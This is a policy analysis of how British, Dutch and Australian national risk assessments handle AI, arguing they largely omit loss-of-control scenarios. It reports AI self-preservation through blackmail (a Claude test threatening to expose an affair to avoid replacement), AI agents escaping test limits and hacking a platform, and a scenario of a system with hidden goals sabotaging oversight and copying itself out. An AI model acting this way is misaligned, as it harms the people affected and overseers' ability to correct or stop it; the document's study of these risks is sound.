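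The Chronic Risks Analysis reports that computing power and AI capability are growing very fast, but it does not discuss what frontier systems might be able to do in 5 or 10 years. This is the most surprising gap in this part of the analysis. The possible futures it describes concern how workers, criminals and governments react to a technology that seems to stay much as it was in 2025, apart from being easier to obtain.

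**Links to other risks.** A diagram at the end of the entry connects AI to seven other risks. Two of them are acute.

| Linked risk | Type | How AI contributes |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber attack | Acute | People could use AI to carry out more sophisticated attacks |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attack | Acute | People may use frontier AI to design biological weapons |
| Serious and organised crime | Chronic | Gangs become more effective and harder to detect |
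| Fraud and illicit finance | Chronic | False information is more convincing, and automation increases the scale |
| Disinformation and misinformation | Chronic | AI produces more convincing falsehoods, and people also spread falsehoods about AI |
| Disproportionate impacts on vulnerable people | Chronic | Biased data causes harm, and job losses could increase inequality |
| Dominance of global technology companies | Chronic | Large companies tend to own frontier AI tools, which adds to their power |

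The warning about biological weapons appears only in this diagram. The main text covers security risks and malicious actors in general, and cyberattacks several times, but never mentions biology. This is odd, because a biological attack is probably the most lethal possibility in the entry. The entry also doesn't explain how AI might help an attacker, how close current models are to being useful for this, or what the government is doing about the problem.

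The 2023 register left open which acute risks AI affects, and the diagram is the clearest indication in the entry. Both acute risks in the diagram are attacks carried out by people. It does not link AI to any of the accidents and system failures in the register, such as a failure of the electricity grid or of a bank's technology, although AI could plausibly contribute to those too.

### The missing scenario: AI acting on its own

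The entry focuses on frontier AI but does not discuss autonomous action, misalignment or loss of control. In most of the harms it covers, a person uses AI to do damage or tampers with a model. In the others, AI reproduces a bias in its data, or employers and companies adopt it for ordinary commercial reasons. None of the harms involves a system pursuing an aim that its developers and users did not intend, or resisting an attempt to correct it.

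The nearest phrase is in the definition, which mentions advances "outpacing safety measures". These measures could be methods for keeping a powerful system under control, or they could equally be the filters that stop a chatbot from helping a criminal, in which case the subject is misuse. The rest of the entry does not explain the phrase, although it gives several examples of misuse and of disruption to jobs.

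Two other passages in the Chronic Risks Analysis come close to describing a loss of control. The analysis says that AI can produce "biased or harmful outputs", but it attributes these to biases in the training data, which makes them an ordinary malfunction. It also mentions an arms race. Such a race could lead developers to release systems before they know how to control them, but the analysis concludes instead that countries would find it harder to agree on how to manage the misuse of AI.

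The entry does not mention a gradual loss of control over AI, although this is exactly the kind of long-term, system-wide danger that the chronic method was designed for. One defence is that the entry is short and its lists are only examples. Another is that chronic risks are gradual by definition, but this would only explain leaving out a sudden escape by an AI system.

The government may have analysed the subject in private, as it did with end-to-end encryption, which lets only the sender and recipient read a message. Encryption is on the list of 26 chronic risks but has no published entry, and a note explains that the analysis of its effects is under review. There is no similar note about AI, so readers have no reason to think any of the assessment is missing.

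The omission of loss of control from the AI entry in the *Chronic Risks Analysis* matters more because ministers have relied on the document. In his February 2026 answer about loss-of-control scenarios, Dan Jarvis pointed to both the analysis and the 2025 register, according to Parallel Parliament.

In autumn 2026, another minister told Parliament that the government must prepare for serious incidents in which AI agents "behave unexpectedly or act beyond their instructions" (Narayan, *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, 2026). The AI entry, published 15 months earlier, gives departments and businesses no such scenario to plan with.

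## Where British documents place loss of control

On 20 February 2026, the member of Parliament Iqbal Mohamed asked the Cabinet Office whether the next National Risk Register would include AI loss-of-control scenarios. Dan Jarvis replied five days later. He pointed to AI's place among the chronic risks and said that officials keep the register's scenarios under review, but he did not commit to including loss of control. He also said that the science department had its own AI risk register, which included loss-of-control scenarios, according to the copy of his answer on Parallel Parliament, a website that republishes parliamentary records.

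The edition Mohamed asked about came out on 14 July. The Cabinet Office named five of the edition's seven new risks in its announcement, and loss of control was not one of those five.

### The science department's AI risk register

The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology set up the Central AI Risk Function, a team of policymakers and AI experts, in autumn 2023 and introduced the register the same year. Feryal Clark, then a minister in the department, told Parliament in September 2024 that the register identifies individual AI risks to national security, the economy and society, and helps the government reduce their likelihood and impact (Parallel Parliament). Jarvis's 2026 description of the register also included defence.

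According to a February 2024 answer, also on Parallel Parliament, the team assesses and monitors the risks and identifies who in government should own each one; the science department handles measures that cut across several areas; and other departments and regulators deal with AI risks within their own remits. The House of Lords Library adds that the team works with the AI Security Institute to reduce risks including loss of control. The Government Digital Service's *AI Risk Management Toolkit* encourages departments to keep a log of AI risks and share it with the team. Because the toolkit is about AI tools that departments use themselves, these logs are more likely to reveal faulty software than a system that has escaped its developer.

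The Conservative government promised to publish the register. When asked in 2024 how many risks it contained, the department gave no number but said that publication would begin "from Spring 2024" (Parallel Parliament). Labour won the general election that July. In December, Lord Vallance, a minister in the new government, said only that it was "considering how best to engage the wider public" on AI risks (Parallel Parliament). No public version seems to have followed, although ministers still described the register as "actively maintained" in February 2025 (Parallel Parliament).

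Outsiders therefore know very little about the contents. In their answers, ministers do not say how many risks the register lists, whether it scores them, what period it covers, or who owns the loss-of-control risk. They also do not describe the loss-of-control scenarios, so outsiders cannot tell whether these involve a sudden escape, a slow handover of decisions, or both. The team's own policymakers and experts see the register, and departments that own a risk presumably see at least that entry, but nothing in the answers suggests that local resilience forums, hospitals or electricity companies see any of it.

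The connection to the national assessment is just as unclear. In December 2025, Kanishka Narayan, the minister for AI, said that science department officials regularly reported risks from the classified National Security Risk Assessment that related to the department's work to senior leaders, and that an audit and risk committee then examined them. His answer, in Parallel Parliament's *Department for Science, Innovation and Technology* (2025), does not mention the AI risk register. He was answering a narrow question about who the department's chief risk officer for national security was, so the omission may mean little.

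The national assessment selects its candidates from departments' own registers, so the science department could have proposed loss of control at any time after 2023. It may never have done so, or the steering group may have put the proposal aside for lack of evidence. Or the classified assessment may contain a scenario that the government considers too sensitive to publish. Jarvis's answer is consistent with all three possibilities. If there is a classified scenario, local resilience forums could still plan for the risk, but most businesses and charities could not.

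In July 2026 the UK government broke up the science department. The *machinery of government changes fact sheet* (2026), first published on 22 July, announced that other departments would take over its functions. According to the Institute for Government, a think tank, responsibility for AI is now in the Cabinet Office and a new Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet. It is not clear who keeps the AI risk register now, but the change removes one possible obstacle, because the Cabinet Office also runs the national register. The fact sheet came out eight days after the national register's 2026 edition, too late to influence it.

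### Unanswered questions about preparedness

Beyond the Vote's *Written questions by Mohamed* lists several other questions that Mohamed asked on the same day. He asked whether the science department was the lead department for loss of control, whether it had run scenario exercises, how preparations were coordinated across government, and whether ministers should have legal powers to direct AI developers during an incident. Acute risks normally get a lead department, and some also get an exercise.

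The department sent the same four-paragraph reply to each of these questions. It said that many experts take the possibility seriously and that the AI Security Institute is researching it. It also mentioned the Alignment Project, a consortium distributing up to £27 million for research into AI systems that follow people's goals, and said the government would legislate where evidence showed serious gaps. It did not say whether there is a lead department or whether an exercise has been held.

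Another question was about how the department defined loss of control and whether other departments used the same definition. Parallel Parliament shows that it received the same text in reply. The government had commissioned a study of emergency preparedness for loss-of-control incidents from RAND, a US-based research organisation, which published it in July 2025. According to the House of Lords Library, RAND recommended that governments and developers agree on a clear definition and on criteria for detecting an incident. It also recommended that developers have procedures for escalating and containing incidents, and that governments consider making reports mandatory.

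The government may have prepared more than the replies show. Departments often use standard text for similar questions, and a minister might not want to describe emergency plans in public. Still, when asked specifically about coordination across government, Narayan mentioned neither the Central AI Risk Function nor its register, according to Parallel Parliament. Jarvis had cited that register eight days earlier. Narayan's omission would be strange if the register were the government's main tool for preparing for a loss of control, but less strange if officials mostly use it to track risks.

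Later in March, Narayan answered a question about how the AI Security Institute learns of incidents involving autonomous systems in critical infrastructure. He said the institute collaborates with AI developers and shares its insights with departments (Parallel Parliament). He did not identify any way for a power or water company to report an incident to the institute.

### Warnings from MI5 and government scientists

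Loss of control is much easier to find in official texts outside the risk registers. Sir Ken McCallum, director general of the UK's domestic security service, MI5, included it in his annual threat update on 16 October 2025. The House of Lords Library quotes his warning about "non-human, autonomous AI systems which may evade human oversight and control". He said he was not forecasting a Hollywood film, and described these as potential future risks that MI5 needed to "scope out". The speech is evidence that MI5 was studying the problem, but not that it thought the danger was close.

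McCallum also said that AI might never "mean" harm, but that ignoring its potential to cause harm would be reckless. MI5 mostly deals with people who do mean harm, such as terrorists and foreign spies, so he was extending the idea of a threat beyond misuse.

The Government Office for Science, which advises ministers on scientific evidence, had already covered loss of control in *Future Risks of Frontier AI* in October 2023. According to that paper, as cited by the House of Lords Library, nobody knows how quickly AI systems will develop the abilities needed to undermine human control, or whether they would use them. The harm would depend on a system's objectives and powers. Some experts think that an AI with control over weapons or financial systems could threaten humanity's existence.

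The AI entry in the *Chronic Risks Analysis* uses examples from this paper, so officials probably knew about loss of control when they left it out.

The AI Security Institute has given the most direct warning. In December 2025 it reported that some of the capabilities an AI model would need to evade human control were improving, and that unintended behaviour could, in the worst case, lead to "catastrophic, irreversible loss of control". In January 2026 a peer put this warning and McCallum's to the government, in the exchange recorded in Westminster Brief's *Superintelligent AI*. In another Lords debate that month, a speaker quoted the institute and expressed particular concern about military uses, according to Westminster Brief.

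### The government's scenarios for 2030

The fullest public description of AI systems escaping control is in the Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), published on 15 June, a month before the new risk register. The office worked with the AI Security Institute and the science department to update scenarios it had developed in 2023 and published in 2025. The new set has five imagined versions of 2030.

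The office built the scenarios by combining six uncertainties, such as how capable AI becomes, how widely people use it, and whether it remains controllable. Each scenario has a score from 1 to 5 for each uncertainty. The "security" score covers both misuse and control. A score of 1 means that systems often evade human control and people cannot fully explain the systems' reasoning. A score of 5 means that systems act as intended and remain under control, though some misuse continues.

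| Scenario | Security score | What happens to human control |
|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | 4 | Agents sometimes surprise their operators, for example by deleting emails |
| Open Frontier | 2 | Operators occasionally lose control of systems, which then evade shutdown |
| Augmented Growth | 5 | Systems generally act as intended, because earlier incidents led to better safety methods |
| Transformation Economy | 4 | Systems generally act as intended, but people overrule them less and less |
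| Take-Off | 1 | The leading system has hidden goals and controls critical systems |

Systems escape human control in Take-Off and, occasionally, in Open Frontier. In Take-Off, AI outperforms human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks from 2029. The leading system acquired goals during training that involve resisting human control, and its operators have not noticed. Competition between the United States and China leads people to dismiss safety concerns and give the system control of critical services. It secretly sabotages work that could limit its autonomy, and a leaked memo suggests that it tried to copy itself to an outside server. But each incident looks isolated and each fix seems to work, so there is no obvious day to declare an emergency. The Government Office for Science says in its outlook to 2040 that the most extreme result could be an existential threat.

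Open Frontier would be more useful to an emergency planner. It ties with Slow Burn for the lowest capability score of the five, although its AI is still substantially better than the AI of 2026. Operators lose control of some systems because of misalignment, sabotage, or failures that spread between agents. The runaway systems coordinate vast numbers of copies of themselves and gather resources, and some cause service outages that people outside the AI industry would notice. The office concludes that AI systems outside human control could do significant harm even without dramatic improvements in capability.

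Transformation Economy comes closest to a gradual loss of control. People keep the final say on major decisions but use it less and less. In the longer term, the office expects them to become "increasingly disempowered" even if the systems remain secure.

The front page carries the disclaimer "This is not a statement of policy." The office does not estimate how likely any scenario is, and says the real future will contain elements of all five. It also assumes the UK government does not intervene, so that departments can test their policies against each scenario. This assumption makes the bad outcomes somewhat less informative as forecasts, because ministers would probably react to a series of rogue systems.

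The office recommends using the scenarios for contingency planning as well as for testing policy, but they can't replace a reasonable worst-case scenario because they don't specify how many people an incident would injure or how long an outage would last. A hospital, for example, could not use them to decide how much generator fuel to store. The scenarios do make it harder to argue that the subject is too distant for the 2026 register, which assesses accidents over a five-year period ending in 2031.

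### Incidents and promises since July 2026

In July 2026, several OpenAI agents escaped the limits of a test by communicating through an unsanctioned message board. They then hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. Dame Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, described the incident in a letter to Narayan dated 4 September, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (House of Commons, 2026). She asked what reporting requirements applied to such incidents, what this one meant for the UK's safety framework, and whether voluntary commitments from AI companies were still sufficient. The incident was far from a national emergency, but it gave officials a real case to study.

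The government announced new measures on 12 October in the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026). It said that the National Cyber Security Centre and the AI Security Institute were working on how to respond to incidents involving AI agents. It warned that a major incident could develop faster and spread more widely than the incidents governments are designed to handle, and that responding would require new expertise.

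The announcement also describes loss of control as a risk "where autonomous AI systems evade human oversight", which is more of a definition than the science department gave in March. The government said it would consider using the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill and related rules to protect essential services, such as hospitals and utilities, from this risk. It would also look at ways to identify and report near misses. The government had yet to work out the details of these plans.

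On 29 November, the AI Security Institute (2026) wrote to Prime Minister Andy Burnham about the risks, and he read parts of the letter to a parliamentary committee the next day. *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026) reproduces the exchange. The institute told Burnham that AI companies were using AI to build their next models and that this seemed to be speeding up development. It did not know whether AI would eventually be able to build better AI without people. According to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026), the institute also wrote that current safety methods had "significant limitations", with no reliable proof that they would work on more powerful systems.

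Burnham said that humans must always retain control over AI systems. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) presents this as a principle that nations should urgently agree on. Burnham wants an agreement at the G20, the group of major economies, in 2027.

### Division of labour or gap in planning?

One explanation for this pattern is that the government recognises the risk and has sensibly given responsibility for it to the people who understand it best. Preventing a loss of control is technical work, and the AI Security Institute has one team that tests ways to stop AI systems undermining oversight and another that funds alignment research. A flood planner in Cambridgeshire could add little to either team's work.

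The evidence supports this view for research and prevention, but much less for emergency response. When asked about leadership and exercises, ministers described research. In October the government said it was working out how to respond to incidents with AI agents, which suggests that it had no complete plan before then. Specialists may well have a classified plan for the most serious cases, but there is no public evidence of one.

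Loss of control is missing from the list that emergency planners use, at least in the public register. This is probably because officials have kept relying on AI's classification as a chronic risk, even when the question was about a possible emergency. A more critical explanation is that the government left it out to hide the danger, but there is no evidence of this, and a government with that aim would be unlikely to have published *AI Scenarios 2030*.

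Both descriptions can be true, because specialists can work on a danger while the people who would deal with its consequences have no scenario to prepare for. If a runaway AI system disrupted telecoms or hospital computers, the organisations affected would need backup procedures and a government contact. Their plans for cyberattacks and outages would cover some of this but not help them tell whether the system was still active or when it was safe to reconnect. The AI Security Institute is probably the best source of that expertise in government, and the proposed changes to cyber law could give essential services a formal link to the institute without any change to the national register.

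## The Dutch assessments: AI as a factor in other threats

The Dutch government has mostly treated AI as something that makes existing threats worse, much as the British government does when it considers cyberattacks. But Dutch officials have also publicly judged how likely AI is to take control of people, which British ministers have not done. In December 2024, the civilian intelligence service (AIVD), the military intelligence service (MIVD) and the national coordinator for counterterrorism and security (NCTV) published *Versterkte dreigingen in een wereld vol kunstmatige intelligentie* ("Amplified threats in a world full of artificial intelligence"), which describes the chance that such a loss of control would affect national security as "very small".

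That report is separate from the national risk analysis.

### The 2022 risk analysis

The NCTV commissioned the 2022 analysis from the Analistennetwerk Nationale Veiligheid, a network that has studied national security since 2011. Its seven core members are the public health institute RIVM, the applied research organisation TNO, the foreign policy institute Clingendael, the economic research firm SEO, the justice ministry's research centre WODC, and the two intelligence services. Companies, regional safety authorities and other research institutes also contribute.

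The analysts sorted dangers into nine themes: climate and natural disasters; infectious diseases; major accidents; polarisation, extremism and terrorism; interference in the democratic state; international and military threats; economic threats; cyber threats; and threats to critical infrastructure. Each theme has several categories, and most scenarios illustrate one category. Flooding, for example, is a category in the climate theme, with one scenario for a sea flood and another for a river flood. There are more than 60 scenarios, which experts scored in January and February 2022.

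The experts judged impact on six national interests: territorial, physical, economic and ecological security; social and political stability; and the international legal order. A danger counts as a threat to national security if it could damage at least one of these interests badly enough to disrupt society.

AI is not one of the nine themes. The analysts discuss digitalisation and technological change in their summary but do not mention AI. They also identify four subjects that cut across the themes: climate change, the energy transition, tensions in society and hybrid threats (combinations of hostile acts by a state that fall short of war). They call climate change a "driver" of several threats, and Dutch officials later described AI in much the same way.

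The timing partly explains this, since OpenAI released ChatGPT nine months after the last expert sessions. But AI was already a familiar subject in the Dutch government. In 2021 the government's scientific council had compared it to the steam engine and electricity, as the AIVD, MIVD and NCTV later noted.

Cyber threats were the theme that AI could most obviously affect. An attack on a cloud provider was among the nine scenarios that scored highest on likelihood and impact combined, and collateral damage from cyberattacks was in the highest likelihood class. As with the British cyber entries, AI could affect both scenarios without being listed as a separate scenario. The Analistennetwerk Nationale Veiligheid acknowledged that the knock-on effects of cyber incidents are sometimes hard to estimate.

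The method would have allowed the analysts to treat AI as a danger in itself. It covers accidents as well as deliberate attacks, and a category does not need a scored scenario. Antimicrobial resistance and food crises, for example, each had a category but no scenario, because the analysts considered them slumbering threats.

The closest precedent is geo-engineering, the large-scale manipulation of the climate to limit global warming. The Analistennetwerk Nationale Veiligheid described it as an emerging technology that some countries already use to reduce extreme heat or produce rain. Its long-term side effects are unknown and might include more extreme weather or damage to the ozone layer. It could also cause tension between countries, intentionally or not, and more countries may try it if global climate policy fails. Having described a technology that might do serious unintended harm, the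 analysts could have written a similar passage about advanced AI, including the competitive pressure to use it before anyone understands the side effects.

### The 2024 trend analysis

Two years later, the Analistennetwerk Nationale Veiligheid returned to the subject in its *Trendanalyse Nationale Veiligheid 2024* (2024), which describes what had changed since 2022. The NCTV wanted the analysis as a basis for updating how it carries out the national security strategy. The analysis counts technology among four areas in transition, along with geopolitics, climate policy and the economy.

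This document gives AI its own heading, but as a technology rather than as a threat theme. The in-depth volume covers ten threat themes, the original nine plus organised crime, and then surveys technologies separately. That survey starts with AI, followed by space technology, quantum technology, robotics and autonomous systems, photonics, energy technology and biotechnology.

This is a reasonable place for a technology that affects almost everything. It also means that AI is not one of the threats, so its effects on security have to be covered under the themes. In the chapter on infectious diseases, for example, the Analistennetwerk Nationale Veiligheid thought AI might help laboratories analyse the DNA of possible pathogens very quickly and check waste water for disease. It might also give people with bad intentions easier access to information about harmful agents and how to make them,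 though they would still need money, equipment and materials. The analysts concluded that AI could lessen or worsen the impact of infectious diseases, and that the overall threat had not changed significantly since 2022.

Here AI is a risk driver, and the harm comes from misuse. The approach works well because infectious disease already has a theme, with experts who can judge how easier access to information would change the threat. An AI system that escaped its operators would have no such theme. It might belong under cyber threats, major accidents or critical infrastructure, and the experts on each could reasonably assume that another group was covering it. Even the technology survey lists autonomous systems under a separate heading from AI.

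### The intelligence services' report on AI

In their December 2024 report, AIVD, MIVD and NCTV expected AI to amplify nearly all existing threats to the Netherlands. They organised their findings by the same six national interests as the risk analysis but did not determine how large a threat AI is, so the report contains no scores.

| National interest | What AI could contribute | View in December 2024 |
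|---|---|---|
| Territorial security | Autonomous weapons, faster military decisions, phishing and malware | Already amplifies existing threats |
| Physical security | Terrorist use of military AI, sabotage of self-driving cars, help with chemical or biological weapons | No substantial threat yet |
| Economic security | Dependence on foreign technology companies and states | Could become risky as dependence grows |
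| Ecological security | Heavy use of electricity and cooling water | No known malicious use, and environmental effects that are hard to measure |
| Social and political stability | Disinformation, extremist propaganda, discriminatory decisions | A possible threat that grows as more services use AI |
| International legal order | A technology race, mainly between the United States and China | Already has some influence |

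The assessment started from the premise that AI itself is not a threat, and that the danger lies in how people apply it and what they intend. One person can use ChatGPT to summarise a long research report, and another can use it to write phishing emails. This is a sensible way to think about misuse, but it works badly for misalignment, which does not require anyone to intend harm.

#### Unpredictable systems and autonomous weapons

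The report does cover some unintended harm. AIVD, MIVD and NCTV warned that organisations were relying more on models whose workings were becoming harder to understand. Modern language models have many billions of parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), and even their developers cannot trace how these produce a particular answer. The agencies called this a large and possibly dangerous shortcoming. If organisations develop or use such models carelessly, the results could range from discriminatory decisions to the failure of vital services.

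Attackers can also make a system behave unpredictably, for example by changing an image in ways that a person wouldn't notice but that cause an AI system to misclassify it. A self-driving car could then go through a red light. The first case is a malfunction and the second is sabotage. In both, an engineer could correct the system without it resisting, so neither is the kind of loss of control that worries AI researchers.

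According to AIVD, MIVD and NCTV, at least 30 countries have autonomous defensive weapons that can shoot down incoming threats such as missiles once a person has switched them on. South Korea has a robotic weapon on its border with North Korea that can fire at moving objects autonomously. The agencies noted the ethical objections to letting machines make life-and-death decisions. They said regulation is difficult because much of the technology, such as object detection and navigation, also has peaceful uses, because it is hard to define when a weapon is autonomous, and because countries with strong armies resist restrictions.

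The Kabinet's *Brief van de ministers van Buitenlandse Zaken en van Economische Zaken* (2025), a letter to parliament, mentions that the Netherlands chairs the United Nations expert group on lethal autonomous weapons. The main issue there is how much of a decision a commander should hand over to a machine. A missile defence system that fires at missiles without approval for each shot is still doing what its owner wants. Its operators would have lost control if it began choosing other targets and they could not stop it.

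The report comes a little closer to describing loss of control in its section on cyberattacks. AIVD, MIVD and NCTV described malware that could learn, find new weaknesses by itself and spread to other networks. They added that some experts feared fully autonomous attacks. Because a person would still have launched the malware, this would start as misuse, but it could become a loss of control if the attacker could not stop it.

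#### The judgement on loss of control

AIVD, MIVD and NCTV address loss of control directly in one paragraph at the end of their report. They write that some experts fear it could happen if people leave more and more important decisions to AI, or if AI systems try to extend their own influence. These two possibilities correspond closely to the passive and active forms in Bengio and colleagues' international report. The agencies add that systems would be harder to control if they could survive on their own, copy themselves and modify themselves.

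They judged that no AI system of the time could do these things, although recent research had shown that advanced models could perform some of the relevant tasks. The idea of AI gaining control over people remained controversial. They saw it as no threat to national security "for now" and thought the chance that it could affect national security at some point was very small. In the coming years, they expected the main influence on national security to come from malicious people using AI.

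Unlike the British government's *Chronic Risks Analysis*, this report discusses systems acting against human intent. Its conclusion was defensible in 2024. The report names the abilities that would change this conclusion and describes early evidence of them.

However, gaining control over people is a very demanding test. An AI system could escape its operators, damage a hospital's computers and evade shutdown for a week without controlling anybody. The text gives no likelihood for such an event. "Very small" is also hard to use in planning because it has no number or definite period attached. A chance of 1 in 1,000 over five years might justify a scenario, while 1 in 10 million probably would not.

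The report also expressed more confidence in its introduction than in its outlook. The introduction stated that AI would "certainly" not mean the end of humanity. The outlook acknowledged that systems that survive and copy themselves could not be completely ruled out. It is possible to believe both, but the report contains no argument connecting them.

### A new edition in October 2026

On 16 June 2026, the foreign ministry's security strategy, *Internationale Veiligheidsstrategie 2026-2030* (Ministerie van Buitenlandse Zaken, 2026), confirmed that the 2022 risk analysis and the national security strategy for 2023 to 2029 remained the framework for the whole government.

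Four months later the network finished a successor to the 2022 edition, the *Rijksbrede Risicoanalyse Nationale Veiligheid 2026* (2026), which the government sent to parliament on 16 October. The absence of an AI theme in the 2022 edition is evidence of how analysts saw the subject before ChatGPT, not of what they think now.

The trade press focused on digital risks. *Cyberaanvallen en afhankelijkheid Big Tech bedreigen nationale veiligheid* (Hartholt, 2026) reported that the researchers considered the risks to national security considerably higher than in 2022, and that dependence on foreign technology companies exposed the country to cyberattacks and political pressure. *Cyberaanval op cloudprovider grootste digitale veiligheidsrisico voor Nederland* (Monterie, 2026) reported that an attack on a large cloud company was again one of the most likely scenarios with potentially large consequences.

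One of the new scenarios has caused an argument in parliament that has nothing to do with AI. In the scenario, a "radical anti-establishment party" wins local elections and gains a majority on a handful of municipal councils. Van Houwelingen (2026), in *De Rijksbrede Risicoanalyse Nationale Veiligheid 2026*, questioned the justice minister about it on behalf of the right-wing party Forum voor Democratie. The minister replied on 2 December that he needed more time because he was still waiting for information (Van Weel (2026), in *Uitstel beantwoording vragen van het lid Van Houwelingen over de Rijksbrede Risicoanalyse*). The episode suggests that the network does not avoid scenarios just because they are politically awkward. If analysts leave out a loss of control over AI, the reason is more likely to be a lack of evidence or of a suitable theme than embarrassment.

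Dutch security agencies have meanwhile become much more worried about AI in cyberattacks. In September 2026, the intelligence services, the police, the public prosecutors and others issued a joint warning, introduced in AIVD's *AI versnelt de dreiging* (2026), that AI was making attacks larger and more complex. They called on executives to prioritise cybersecurity. NCTV's *Cybersecuritybeeld Nederland 2026* (2026), the national cyber assessment published in November, predicts that AI will drastically change the field in the coming years and says that Dutch organisations' defences are not improving as fast as the threat is growing. It also predicts that a cyber incident will eventually disrupt society.

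This is a clear change from 2024, when the AIVD, MIVD and NCTV wrote that AI's influence on cyberattacks was not yet clearly visible. The explanation of the threat's source has changed less. In the summary of the new assessment, the NCTV attributes it to foreign states and criminals.

### Does the 2024 judgement still hold?

For about a year and a half after the December 2024 report, ministers mostly repeated its main conclusion. In the letter of 12 December 2025, the Kabinet again told parliament that AI would probably amplify nearly all existing threats. The letter responded to advice on AI and foreign policy, while ministers were preparing an international AI strategy. It mentioned the race to build artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can match people across all intellectual tasks, but did not discuss whether people could control it. A month earlier, researchers at Clingendael,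 a member of the network, had used similar language in the subtitle of a study, which refers to "AI-Augmented Risks to Dutch National Security" (Gomes, Aartsma and colleagues (2025), *From Plausible Tomorrows to Prompt Action on AI*).

The foreign ministry's June 2026 strategy goes slightly further by recognising a danger that does not depend on a hostile user. After AI-driven cyberattacks and disinformation, it lists systems that behave unpredictably and raise questions about human control, though only in part of one sentence.

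Members of parliament have been more explicit. Dassen, a lower-house member for the pro-European party Volt, uses the term *controleverlies* (loss of control) in his 2026 policy paper, *Initiatiefnota van het lid Dassen over kunstmatige intelligentie*. His example is a test in which the AI company Anthropic asked its model Claude to organise a chief executive's emails. The emails showed that the executive was having an affair and planned to replace Claude with another system, and Claude threatened to reveal the affair. Dassen asks what would happen if people tried to switch off an AI that managed the electricity grid.

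The test is better evidence of misalignment than of lost control, since it took place in a secure environment and the researchers could end it at any time. Dassen's question about the grid is still fair, and it is close to what a risk analyst would need for a scenario, but the only scenarios he requests are stress tests of how banks and pension funds would cope with sudden losses caused by AI. He also proposes a global coalition with a non-proliferation treaty for AI, a way to verify how AI chips are used, a council of AI experts, and criminal liability for breaking AI rules.

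He also complains that parliament pays too little attention to the subject. By his count, members have recently introduced about 25 motions on AI a year, just over 0.5% of all motions. Most of those he classified were about opportunities, and only eight asked the government to regulate.

The most direct challenge to the December 2024 report came from Nicolaï, a senator for the Party for the Animals, after OpenAI's agents broke out of a test and hacked Hugging Face in July 2026. In written questions dated 25 September (*Vragen gesteld door de leden der Kamer*), Nicolaï (2026) quoted the report's "very small" assessment and asked whether the incident had given ministers reason to revise it, and whether the intelligence services had included the incident in their analyses.

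The incident does not refute the narrow claim in the 2024 report, because the agents did not gain control over any people. It is much harder to reconcile with the expectation that malicious users would be the main problem, because the agents were carrying out a legitimate test and chose a harmful method that their developer had not intended. Nicolaï asked whether looking mainly for hostile people or states was still adequate in such cases.

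The government was also consulting the public on a new act for the intelligence services. The draft defines the AIVD's security task as investigating people and organisations that seem to pose a serious danger. Nicolaï asked whom or what the service would investigate if an AI system caused damage that nobody wanted. It could be the company, its directors, the developers, the system itself or the computers it runs on. In its explanation of the draft, the government acknowledges that the services have traditionally focused on people and organisations.

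The draft allows the services to start an urgent investigation into an unforeseen threat. Nicolaï also asked whether they could use this power if an autonomous AI system suddenly attacked Dutch critical infrastructure. They might first have to show that the investigation fits one of their existing tasks, in which case they would again face the problem of finding a responsible person or organisation.

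This legal detail could also affect the risk analysis. The AIVD and MIVD are core members of the network that writes the analysis, and they can contribute secret intelligence, which a university cannot. If the law directs them towards people with hostile aims, they will probably have less to offer on an AI system that causes harm without a hostile aim.

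## Australia's national assessments and what they say about AI

The British and Dutch governments each publish a list of national risks. Australia seems to have no equivalent. *AI's national‑security risks are falling through the gaps* (2025), an article by policy researchers in The Strategist, complained that the country "lacks its own national risk assessment" and that this made it hard to compare AI with other threats. The National Emergency Management Agency listed a "National Risk Profile" among its projects in slides from June 2025 (NEMA, 2025), but the profile covers much less than its short name suggests.

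### The National Risk Profile

The profile's full name is the National Natural Hazards Disaster Risk Profile. The most detailed public description is in NEMA's *Incoming Government Brief* (2025), which the agency wrote for a new minister in May 2025 and released under freedom of information law. The first version covers riverine floods, bushfires, tropical cyclones and heatwaves. NEMA began with these four after looking at which natural hazards kill the most people and cost the most money, and at insurance losses. The actuarial firm Taylor Fry delivered the profile on 7 April 2025, using data from a company that models catastrophe losses.

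The profile rates the risk from each hazard in each local government area. Each rating combines the hazard, such as flooding, with exposure (the people and property in its path) and vulnerability (how badly they would be affected). This method works well for hazards that strike particular places, but it would be poorly suited to an AI system, which could fail in every area at the same time.

NEMA says it will consider adding more natural hazard data and "other risk considerations" to the profile, which could broaden it. AI is still an unlikely addition, because NEMA's policy work is on natural hazards, while the Department of Home Affairs handles policy on resilience to all hazards.

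The profile doesn't seem to be public either, as it isn't listed on NEMA's *Reporting and publications* page. NEMA's *Corporate Plan 2024–25 to 2027–28* (2024) describes it as a way to decide where to target the agency's programs, which suggests it is mainly for officials. In July 2025, ministers noted that the first phase was complete and that the profile needed further development (National Emergency Management Ministers' Meeting, *Communiqué*, 2025). Progress since then is hard to follow from outside. NEMA's *Corporate Plan 2026–27* (2026) drops two performance measures, one on information for decision-makers and one on reducing disaster risk, though the agency says the underlying work continues.

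Australian officials have a method for assessing other dangers. PreventionWeb's *National emergency risk assessment guidelines* describes an all-hazards approach that can include risks from technology. Western Australia had assessed 26 of its 28 listed hazards by mid-2018, according to the WA Government's *State Hazard Profile Report*. A national version of this assessment would need a department to run it and a decision to publish the results.

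### The crisis framework

Australia's closest equivalent to an official list of emergencies is an appendix to the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Australian Government Crisis Management Framework* (2024). The department defines a crisis as an event that needs an immediate federal response, outside normal arrangements, to manage "acute consequences". The cause can be natural, human or technological.

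This is close to the British definition of an acute risk. A sudden loss of control over an AI system could meet it, but a gradual one probably could not. The framework excludes prevention, risk reduction, and crises that ministers handle mainly through policy, such as a financial crisis.

For each hazard in the appendix, the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet names a lead minister, a coordinating agency and a senior official. Thirteen entries are for specific kinds of hazard, including transport accidents, energy shortages, space weather and natural disasters (which include meteorite strikes), but none of these is for AI. The fourteenth is for a "novel or ambiguous hazard". The entries have no scores because their purpose is to settle who is in charge.

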